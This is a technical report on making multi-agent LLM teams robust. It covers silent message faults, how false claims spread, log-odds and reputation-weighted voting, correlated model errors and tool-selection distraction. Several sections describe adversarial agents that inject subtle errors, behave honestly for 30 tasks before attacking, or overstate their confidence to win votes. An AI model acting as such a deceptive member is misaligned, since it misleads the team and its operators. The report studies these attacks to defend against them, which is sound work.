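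- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, the worker's evidence goes to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a member that makes the final decision.
- Flat: the same chain, but the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding member.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor gives the task to one worker and judges what comes back.

With faults present, the flat workflow solved 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical workflow. In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat workflow fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching to another model fixed at most 4.5%.

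The size of this gap depends on where the faults occurred. In the main experiment, five of the six fault types affected the handover of evidence, where the flat workflow has its second path. When Zhou and colleagues interfered earlier, with the worker's assignment or its tool results, the workflows differed by less than one percentage point because both paths carried the same incomplete evidence, or none. The 53.0% is therefore evidence that a second path works against faults that occur after it branches off, but it doesn't predict how a flat system would do with the mix of faults that occurs in practice.

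A workflow without a second path can still recover if it gets another chance to obtain the missing information. In the website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows in which a tool's result had gone missing. The worker later received a table of results again in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Jia and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deleted essential information from plans. MetaGPT, whose members can look up earlier messages in a shared pool, still solved more than 90% as many tasks as it did with intact plans. Camel, in which two agents take turns, solved about 67% as many.

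Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the system neither rejected the faulty message nor stopped. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, and the share depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Content corrupted | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Assignment lost | 2.3% |
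| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

When a whole message is missing, some component is usually waiting for it and eventually reports a timeout. A message with a part missing looks like any other, so the next member carries on. In one run, a worker's message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier still accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence didn't support it. The silent failures therefore include some runs with correct answers.

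The second path did little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs, the flat workflow reduced the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, while silent failures went from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Failures with a warning fell by about four-fifths, and just over half of the remaining failures were silent. A team that adds a second path and monitors only warnings will overestimate how much it has reduced failures.

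The program around the agents can fail silently too. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs of hand-designed systems, a model provider's content filter had cut off the orchestrator. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these 26 runs, the benchmark's labels attribute the failure to a member other than the orchestrator.

Different faults need different remedies. Zhou and colleagues compared two remedies on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates rescued 68% of them. Checking whether the required evidence was present, and fetching it again if it wasn't, rescued the other 32%. No failure responded to both. The evidence has to be fetched from the source, because a second copy of a damaged message contains the same damage. Fetching again also fails if the fault affects the new delivery. In a sequential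 workflow, the two remedies together rescued all 18 runs when only the first delivery was faulty and none when later deliveries were faulty too.

### How a false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues model a false claim as an infection that passes from member to member. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that member *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. In the next round it is:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)] × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

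The first term covers a member that already relied on the claim and keeps doing so. The correction rate *δ* is the chance that it drops the claim in a given round. The second term covers a member that did not yet rely on the claim. The product runs over every member *j* whose output member *i* reads, and *β* is the chance that a given one of them passes the claim on. The last bracket is therefore the probability that at least one of them does.

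While few members rely on the claim, it spreads if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *δ*. The spectral radius of the network, *ρ*, measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. It is √*n* for an orchestrator that exchanges messages with *n* members, and *n* − 1 for *n* members that all read one another.

Suppose each member of the example team passes on a false claim 20% of the time and drops one 50% of the time. With the orchestrator and five members, *ρ* is √5, or about 2.24. Multiplying *ρ* by 0.2 gives 0.45, which is below the drop rate of 0.5, so the claim tends to die out. If there is no orchestrator and the five members all read one another, *ρ* is 4, the product is 0.8, and the claim spreads. A checker can help by making members less likely to pass a claim on or more likely to drop it.

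When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to their experiments, they found correction rates (*δ*) between 0 and 0.025, much lower than 50%, so members almost never dropped a claim once they had adopted it. At such rates, nearly any network whose members read one another's output will spread the error. The criterion also fails for a strict one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero but a claim can still travel from the first member to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis that doesn't guarantee anything about a deployed system.

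The experiments used a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, planted in the first agent's instructions. In five of six frameworks, the error reached every member, even in some teams with a reviewer. Its spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached all members, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of members in one framework and 15.9% in the other. An error in an agent's instructions carries more authority than a mistaken search result, so the figures for the central agent better represent the effect of a bad prompt than of an ordinary mistake.

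To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues built a filter between the members. It splits each message into claims and compares each claim with a record of those already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the record and sends conflicting ones back to the sender with the evidence against them. Depending on the setting, it either marks uncertain claims as unverified and passes them on, or looks them up first. If a member keeps sending a rejected claim, the filter removes it after a fixed number of attempts and delivers the rest of the message.

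The table gives averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim. A run counts as successful if it produced a usable result without the claim.

| Method | Successful runs | Tokens per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Members review their own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Claim filter, uncertain claims marked | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim filter, uncertain claims from central agents looked up | 91% | 30,844 |
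| Claim filter, all uncertain claims looked up | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, a guard that checks whole messages | 11% | 19,902 |

The guard that checked whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but few of those runs produced anything usable. The filter instead suppressed individual claims and let the rest of the message through. Looking up every uncertain claim raised the share of final results free of the false claim from 91% to 93% but nearly doubled token use, so it is worthwhile only where an error would have serious consequences.

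Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. Only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defense, and token use was almost five times as high. The results probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because it checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A business with incomplete reference documents would have to leave more claims uncertain. The filter was also less reliable in the LangGraph framework, where the setting that used the fewest tokens kept out only 58% of the claims worded as company policy.

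### Why the studies disagree about hierarchy

Huang and colleagues found hierarchical systems the most resilient, and Kim and colleagues found the least error amplification under a central orchestrator. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, however, the hierarchical workflow did as badly as the chain. These results are compatible because the studies used the same words for different structures and tested different faults.

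| Study | Central structure | Compared with | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A judge that sees several answers to the same subtask | Chains, and equals in conversation | A member writes wrong content |
| Kim and colleagues | An orchestrator that compares several members' work | Members whose outputs an aggregator joins unchecked | Members' own mistakes |
| Zhou and colleagues | A supervisor with a single worker | A chain with a second path for the evidence | Messages get lost, delayed or damaged |

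A central checker catches wrong content if it has something to compare it with, such as a second member's answer or the original source. The supervisor in the third study had one worker and one path, so it had no other source when the evidence went missing. A second information path protects against missing content and also helps when content is damaged on the way. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence during the handover, the flat workflow gained more than 40 percentage points because its second path still carried the undamaged version. If the worker had made the mistake itself, both paths would have delivered it.

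A system can have both protections, but no central structure protects a system from errors at its center. The faulty task distributors in Huang and colleagues' systems and the errors planted in Xie and colleagues' hubs did the most damage because all the other agents relied on those distributors and hubs.

### A structure for the example team

The example team can reasonably keep its centralized structure, because the orchestrator can compare the three searchers' findings, even though A and B share a model. On Kim and colleagues' web-browsing benchmark, which is the closest to the team's work, independent members scored 35% worse than a single agent, a centralized team scored about the same, and a decentralized team scored 9% better. That small advantage is a reason to let members read one another's findings, but false claims would also spread more easily, and the team would have no orchestrator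 to stop them.

The main weakness of the centralized design is that the checker sees only what the orchestrator forwards. In the earlier example, searcher C's wrong findings got into 40 drafts a day, and the checker caught 30 of them. Suppose that in 20 other tasks a day, the orchestrator also omits an important condition from both the draft and the findings it forwards. The checker can't notice any of these omissions, so 30 faulty answers reach customers each day. If the searchers send the checker a copy of their findings directly, and it catches three-quarters of the omissions, the number falls to 15. The copies don't help with the 10 wrong findings that the checker sees but misses. To catch those, it needs the sources, or a searcher that makes different mistakes.

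These copies add three links to the team's existing five, and they should go in one direction only. The hybrid systems that Kim and colleagues tested used about 60% more tokens than the centralized ones and had more coordination failures, because their members held conversations. The checker should also receive the customer's original question, so it can notice when the orchestrator has garbled the assignment. Its instructions should not describe any member as reliable.

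The operators can test the new structure with three sets of 100 tasks. They change a figure in C's finding in the first set, delete half of the finding in the second, and alter the orchestrator's assignment in the third. For each set, they count how many answers fail and how many of those failures set off an alarm. With 100 tasks, a measured failure rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough for them to distinguish a serious weakness from a minor one.

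The tax specialist needs its own test set, because a random sample of 100 tasks contains only about two tax questions. Collecting 100 tax questions takes five days at the team's usual volume. This structure also protects the tax specialist less than any other member, because no other member can supply a second answer to compare with. The checker therefore has to work from the documents that the specialist used.

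## Giving unreliable members less weight

When several members answer the same question, the orchestrator can down-weight the less reliable ones instead of halting them. This takes five steps:

1. Estimate how often each member is right.
2. Turn the estimate into a weight.
3. Reduce the combined weight of members that tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Add up the weights behind each answer and choose the heaviest.
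5. Update the estimates when the operators learn the right answer.

The method needs answers that either match or differ, such as a yes or no, a number or a category. If the orchestrator writes a synthesis instead, its instructions can include the weights, but their effect then depends on how the model applies them.

### Estimating how often a member is right

The best evidence of a member's reliability comes from questions with known answers. Operators can mix test questions into regular work or use real tasks whose outcomes they learn later. It is easier to have another model judge the members or to count how often each one agrees with the others, but both methods can favor members that share the judge's or the majority's mistakes.

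Raw accuracy is misleading when it is based on few results. If the example team's tax specialist gets its first 20 questions right, its raw accuracy is 100%, and a weight based on that figure would let it overrule everyone else. A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The specialist then has 21 successes out of 22, or 95%, and the correction matters less as real results accumulate.

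### Turning accuracy into a weight

Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the start. Member *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, whichever answer is true, and the members' errors are independent. If the true answer is yes, each member that voted yes did so with probability *p*ᵢ and each that voted no with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. If the true answer is no, the two probabilities swap. Dividing the first case by the second shows how strongly the votes favor yes:

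P(votes | yes) / P(votes | no) = ∏ (yes voters) *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) × ∏ (no voters) (1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ

Taking the logarithm turns the products into a sum. Each yes voter adds ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)), each no voter subtracts it, and yes is the more likely answer if the total is positive. The best weight for a member is therefore its log-odds:

*w*ᵢ = ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ))

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
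|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

A member that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that no other rule does better under these assumptions and extends the result to questions with *K* options. If all wrong options are equally likely, the weight is ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). With four options, a member that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight of 0.69, because it beats the 25% expected from guessing.

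Suppose three independent members have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. A plain majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best member alone. With log-odds weights, the best member has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81, so the best member decides every question and the team is right 90% of the time. If the other two were each 80% accurate, they would outweigh the best member whenever they agreed on a different answer.

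### Members that share mistakes

Suppose that on difficult yes-or-no questions, searchers A and B are each right 70% of the time and searcher C is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, A and B would have a combined log-odds weight of 1.69, compared with 1.39 for C, so they should override C when they agree with each other. The team would then be right 82.6% of the time.

But A and B are a clone group. If they always give the same answer, they win every vote, and the team is right only 70% of the time. Counted as one source, they get a combined weight of 0.85, so C decides the vote and the team is right 80% of the time.

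In practice, clones don't make exactly the same mistakes, because they may find different pages and their outputs vary at random. The overlap can be expressed as an error correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the probability is:

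P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)) √(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

The probability that A and B are both wrong is 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*, and the probability that both are right is 0.49 + 0.21*ρ*. When they agree, their joint weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. This weight falls below C's once *ρ* exceeds about 0.21, and the orchestrator should then follow C even when A and B both disagree with it, provided that C's errors are independent of theirs.

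### How often different models make the same mistake

An error correlation of 0.21 is low for current models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

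Gorbett and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to test 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

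The formula shows why diversity helped so little. If two members are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each member's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. Greater accuracy can therefore help more than greater diversity.

For larger groups, a standard formula converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes:

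*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As the group grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/*ρ*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1, whose combined vote is about as stable as that of ten independent members. Four papers report measurements: Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026). The effective votes in the second and third rows were calculated from the published correlations.

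| Source | Models and task | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models judging how one sentence relates to another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Chen | 15 models on mathematics, science and general knowledge | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 models making trading calls | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The last two correlations probably overstate how similarly the models reason, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong at once. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

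Hard questions can also make independent members fail together. Kohli tested this by grouping the questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 13% to 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, so most of the gap had another cause. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may still be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli treated the annotators' majority answer as correct.

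### What a vote can and cannot recover

Shared errors also limit how much better weights can help. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the questions in the main test, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when the right answers were available. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, also closed at most 11%. In two further tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

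Chen shows that if all members are wrong at once on a share *β* of the questions, no rule that picks one of their answers can be right more often than 1 − *β*. Suppose the best searcher in the example team gets 50 of the day's 1,000 tasks wrong, and all three searchers are wrong on 30 of those 50. Even perfect weights could then correct at most 20 of the best searcher's errors a day.

Pairwise correlations are a poor guide to this limit, so operators should count the tasks on which every member fails. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The measured 5.2% is only 17 problems, but its 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) lies above the prediction.

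Agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The problem matters most when members approve or reject a draft. Suppose three checkers each approve a bad draft 20% of the time. All three will approve it 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when errors overlap more on bad drafts than on good ones.

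### Updating weights after each task

Unlike log-odds weights, multiplicative weight updates don't require an estimate of each member's accuracy or assume that errors are independent. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the best-known version, the weighted majority algorithm, in 1989. Every member starts with a weight of 1, and the system chooses the answer with the most total weight. When it learns the right answer, it halves the weight of every member that was wrong.

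The algorithm comes with a guarantee for any sequence of yes-or-no questions. Whenever the system makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes, the total weight of *n* members is therefore at most *n*(3/4)ᴹ. The best member has made *m* mistakes and still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't be more than the total. Solving for *M* gives:

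*M* ≤ 2.41 (*m* + log₂ *n*)

If the best of three searchers makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, the system makes at most 124. A randomized version has a tighter guarantee. It picks one member to follow, with probability proportional to the member's weight, and multiplies the weight of each wrong member by 1 − *η*, where *η* is at most one half. On average it makes at most (1 + *η*)*m* + ln(*n*)/*η* mistakes, where *m* is the number of mistakes the best member makes and *n* is the number of members. For the same three searchers, that is 66 mistakes if *η* is 0.1.

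The guarantee holds even if the members share every mistake, but it ensures only that the team will do nearly as well as its best member. It also requires the team to learn the right answer after every task, and many teams don't.

### Credibility scores

Often the operators know only whether the team's final answer was good. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, therefore divide a reward for the final answer among the members. Each member starts with a credibility score of 0.5, and after each task the system computes:

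new score = old score × (1 + *η* × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one, and *η* sets the speed of learning. The contribution measures how much a member influenced the answer. For members that work separately, it can be a Shapley value, which is the average change in the reward when that member's answer is added to each possible subgroup of the others. A judge model instead reads the conversation and estimates the contributions when the group is large, because the number of subgroups doubles with each added member, or when members talk, because they influence one another.

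If *η* is 0.1 and a member contributes 0.4 to each bad answer, its score falls by 4% each time and halves after 17. Implementations of the formula that use Shapley values need a check on the signs, because a member that made the answer worse has a negative contribution, and multiplying that contribution by a negative reward would raise the member's score.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models and told three members of each team to introduce subtle errors. On grade-school math problems, giving the coordinator credibility scores raised the accuracy of a team running on Qwen2.5 from 65% to 75.5%. A plain majority vote was more accurate still on those problems, even though most members were adversaries. Some of the adversaries switched to the right answer after reading the honest members' messages, which a determined attacker would not do.

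The scores depend on the quality of the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much smaller judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on the same problems fell by 54%. They note that if a team needs a stronger model as judge, giving that model the task itself might work better.

### Byzantine members and reported confidence

In distributed computing, a Byzantine member is one that may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different members. Classical protocols let the honest members agree as long as fewer than a third of all members are Byzantine, so a team of seven can tolerate two. This limit applies to members that must reach agreement without a trusted coordinator. If a trusted orchestrator receives every answer directly, it only needs the right answers to carry more weight than the wrong ones.

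In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weight members by confidence. Each member gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of any neighbor that is more confident. The system finally chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and breaks ties by number of supporters. The confidence comes from either the member's own statement or a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

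With six of seven members faulty, the version with probes chose the right answer every time, both on math problems and on questions that test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The version with self-reported confidence was right on 90% to 100% of the math problems but only 20% to 40% of the refusal questions. In one layout, with a faulty member at the center, exchanging answers cut the share of members with the right answer on the refusal questions from 17% to 4%.

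These results are weak evidence about real attackers. Each test used ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because a strong model tended to get them right and a weak one wrong. The "Byzantine" members were the weaker model and had no instructions to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can help a system find its most capable member, but not that the system can tolerate six deceptive members.

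When members report their own confidence, a single member that overstates it could make the whole team choose a wrong answer. Suppose six members give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95 and the seventh gives a wrong one with 1.00. Every neighbor adopts the wrong answer, and it would also win the final comparison of averages. A probe is harder to manipulate because the member doesn't write the number itself, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer. If a team has only self-reported confidence, the operators should first use questions with known answers to check how often each member is right at each confidence level it reports.

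### Reputation with a cap on clone groups

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, combine most of these ideas in a system for members that answer the same question. It works as follows:

1. It scores each answer by how well it agrees with the others, counting members on the same model as one source, and by the verdict of a small verifier model.
2. It looks for signs of manipulation, such as false claims that everyone agrees. It can block up to three suspicious answers out of ten, plus any response that contains no readable answer.
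3. It takes each member's weight from past tasks, raises it if the current answer scores above the median, and lowers it for current or past suspicious behavior.
4. It caps the weight of each clone group and selects seven of the ten members, from at least three groups if possible.
5. It takes a weighted vote and only then updates the members' records.

A blocked answer of median quality keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight. The cap limits a group of *m* clones to the following total:

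largest weight in the group × [1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1)]

Three equal clones together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. If the example team applied this cap to its log-odds weights, A and B's combined weight on the difficult questions would be at most 0.90. C would outweigh them with 1.39, so the team would be right 80% of the time.

The factor of 0.15 is a fixed choice rather than a measured correlation. It suits clones that nearly always agree but can be too strict for two members that share a model but use different documents. The cap leaves the weights of different models unchanged, although their errors overlap too. Operators who find a high correlation between two models can put them in one group.

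Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep and seven simpler methods on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Each group had ten members, three of which were malicious in the attacked runs. The task in GoEmotions is to identify the emotions in a text, and the F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping labels.

| Benchmark | Best other method, clean | MiniRep, clean | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
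|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, F1 | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

The advantage is large only on MATH. Without attackers, a plain majority vote was the best of the other methods on three of the four measures, and it also beat MiniRep on two of these. Under attack, the plain vote's score fell by 15.5 percentage points on MATH and 27.75 on HumanEval Pro.

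It is unclear how much reputation contributed to the gain on MATH. MiniRep used the verifier's scores before each vote, while the other reputation methods received them only after voting, for use on later tasks. Checking the current answers may therefore explain much of the difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep's parts separately. MiniRep's combined detector also missed most malicious answers, flagging about 35% of them on MATH and 10% on HumanEval Pro. The tests included no debate between members.

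### Good records that mislead

A member can earn a high weight on easy tasks and keep it on hard ones, where it is less reliable. Suppose each searcher in the example team is right on 95% of ordinary questions but only 50% of yes-or-no tax questions, while the tax specialist is right on 90% of those tax questions. Only 2% of tasks concern tax, so a searcher's overall accuracy is still 94.1%, which gives it a weight of 2.77. The specialist's weight is 2.20. On tax questions, one searcher that is guessing would therefore overrule the specialist.

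The remedy is to keep a separate record for each kind of task. The searchers' weight on tax questions then falls to zero, and the specialist decides. The weights take longer to learn this way, because only 20 tax questions arrive each day. After five days, a measured accuracy of 90% still has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Until there is enough data, the operators can base the weights on test questions rather than on the overall record.

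A member can also be reliable for a while and then start giving bad answers. This may be an attack, but it also happens when a provider changes a model or a member's documents go out of date. A simple average of past results reacts too slowly to this change. After 100 good answers in a row, a member has to give 100 bad ones before its average falls to one half.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives old evidence less weight. Each member keeps a count of good and bad conduct for each member it deals with, and multiplies both counts by a fixed factor below one before adding a new observation. If the factor is 0.9, the score of a member with a long perfect record falls below one half after seven bad answers in a row. Members can also ask one another for their records, but they reject reports that differ too much from their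 own experience, so a liar can't easily ruin another member's reputation.

In a test on general-knowledge questions with three adversaries among five members, this system answered 83.0% correctly when it used reputation and 33.3% when it didn't. The adversaries had instructions to mislead from the start, so the test does not show how the system handles a member that starts out reliable and later becomes adversarial.

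Zhang and colleagues tested attackers that behaved honestly for the first 30 tasks. On HumanEval Pro, with a mix of strong and weak models, attackers that then attacked on every task reduced a plain vote's score to between 45% and 48%. MiniRep scored 81% to 82%, and the best simpler reputation method in each setting scored 78% to 81%. In MiniRep, a member's recent-quality rating falls quickly after a bad answer and recovers slowly, and a suspicious record starts to fade only after several good answers in a row. A member can regain weight only if it still receives tasks.

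### Judges that favor agreement

When no right answers are available, scoring members against the majority's answer would rank the example team's best searcher last. If A and B always agree, they always form the majority, so each appears to be right 100% of the time. C matches them on only 62% of the difficult questions, although it is right on 80%. Each update would then shift more weight to A and B.

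A judge model can cause the same problem because it tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

MiniRep groups clones to reduce their effect, but it is still vulnerable to mistakes that different models share. Agreement measures normally make up a quarter of its quality assessment, and the verifier that supplies the other three quarters also receives the number of members that support each answer. If most models make the same error, a correct member can therefore get a low score for that task, which also lowers its reputation on later ones.

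Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require known correct answers. It gives two members a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both members accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The check can't detect members that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a clean result doesn't show that their agreement is reliable. Showing that requires known correct answers. A small sample of answers checked by people each week is enough to reveal a judge that consistently favors one clone group.

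### A correct minority

Even with accurate weights, the only member that is right can be outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their errors looked like a consensus.

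Counting the votes differently can't fully solve this, because the same pattern of votes can occur whether the majority or the minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses what happened during a debate, as well as the votes, to decide when to overturn the majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind the answers rather than only counting them.

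The example team can do this by checking answers when its members disagree. On the difficult questions, the clones and C are both right 56% of the time, both wrong 6% of the time, and in disagreement 38% of the time. If C decides all disagreements, the team is right on 80% of the questions. If the orchestrator sends each disagreement to the checker, along with both sides' sources, and the checker picks the right side nine times out of ten, the team is right on 90%. No rule based on disagreement can catch the 6% of cases where everyone agrees on a wrong answer, so those errors remain.

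These checks use tokens, so the orchestrator can reserve them for informative dissent. Dissent from a member on a different model or from a specialist in its own field is worth checking, while dissent from only one of several clones is more likely to be random variation. The operators should also record each rejected answer that later proves right. Otherwise the member's score reflects only the final decision, and the member loses weight even though its answer was correct.

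### When a plain vote or one strong model is better

If the members are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their log-odds weights are all the same and a plain vote is optimal. A plain vote is also safer when the members are roughly equal and the operators have little data. Three independent members with a true accuracy of 80% are right 89.6% of the time by plain majority. If each were tested on only 20 questions, it would not be unusual to measure 90% for one and 70% for the other two. Weights based on those measurements would let the first member outvote the others, and the team's accuracy would fall to 80%. A cautious operator therefore starts with equal weights and changes them only when the measured differences are larger than their margins of error.

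Even a plain vote needs to count members that share a model as one source from the start. The operators know which members these are, so this requires no performance data.

One strong model is better than a weighted vote when its weight exceeds that of all the others combined, since their votes then never change the result. It can also be better when its weight is smaller. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one on tasks with checkable answers, unless the system could tell from the question which model would be right. A team can test this by comparing the best member alone with the plain and weighted votes on a few hundred questions with known answers. If neither vote beats the best member by more than the margin of error, the other members are not worth running as voters, though one of them may still be useful as a checker or for a kind of task that the strong model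 handles badly.

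## Keeping irrelevant candidates out of the choice

Weights determine how much an answer counts once a member has given it. By then, the orchestrator has already chosen which members and tools to call and which documents to read, usually from a list in which most candidates have nothing to do with the task. An irrelevant candidate can do harm in three ways:

- The orchestrator calls an irrelevant tool or member.
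- An irrelevant document or message enters the context and makes the answer worse.
- An irrelevant option changes which of the relevant options the orchestrator picks.

### Calling an irrelevant tool or member

A model picks a tool by comparing the request with the name and description of every tool in its context, so each extra description adds a chance of a false match. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a Qwen model on ToolBench, a public benchmark. The model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time when choosing from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time when choosing from 640. The share of cases in which models called no tool at all also rose from 8% to 19% as more tools were loaded. According to *Tool search tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude's choices start to get significantly worse at 30 to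 50 tools.

Similar tools cause the most trouble. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives the example of two tools named "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". According to *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), such near-duplicates crowd the right tool out of the search results, and even when the search returns it, the model still has to tell it apart from them.

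A router that chooses among team members also has to recognize tasks that rarely occur. Suppose the example team's router recognizes 95% of tax questions and misclassifies 5% of other questions as tax questions. Each day it sends the tax specialist 19 of the 20 tax questions and 49 of the 980 others, so almost three-quarters of the specialist's calls are irrelevant.

### Irrelevant text in the context

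A language model gives each token in its context a score and divides its attention in proportion to the exponential of the scores. For a passage with score *s*, the share is roughly:

share = eˢ / (sum of e to the power of each passage's score)

Attention shares add up to 100%, so any attention that goes to irrelevant passages leaves less for the relevant one. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured the scores in a small Llama model and found that a passage that was on the question's topic but didn't contain the answer competed for attention, on average, about 340 times as strongly as meaningless filler.

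The first few of these hard distractors therefore cause most of the harm. If 100 filler passages surround the right one, their combined weight is 100 units. Replacing ten of them with hard distractors raises the total to 90 + 3,400 = 3,490 units, a 35-fold increase, but replacing another ten only roughly doubles it. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the accuracy of three models with contexts of 128,000 tokens. In one setting, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

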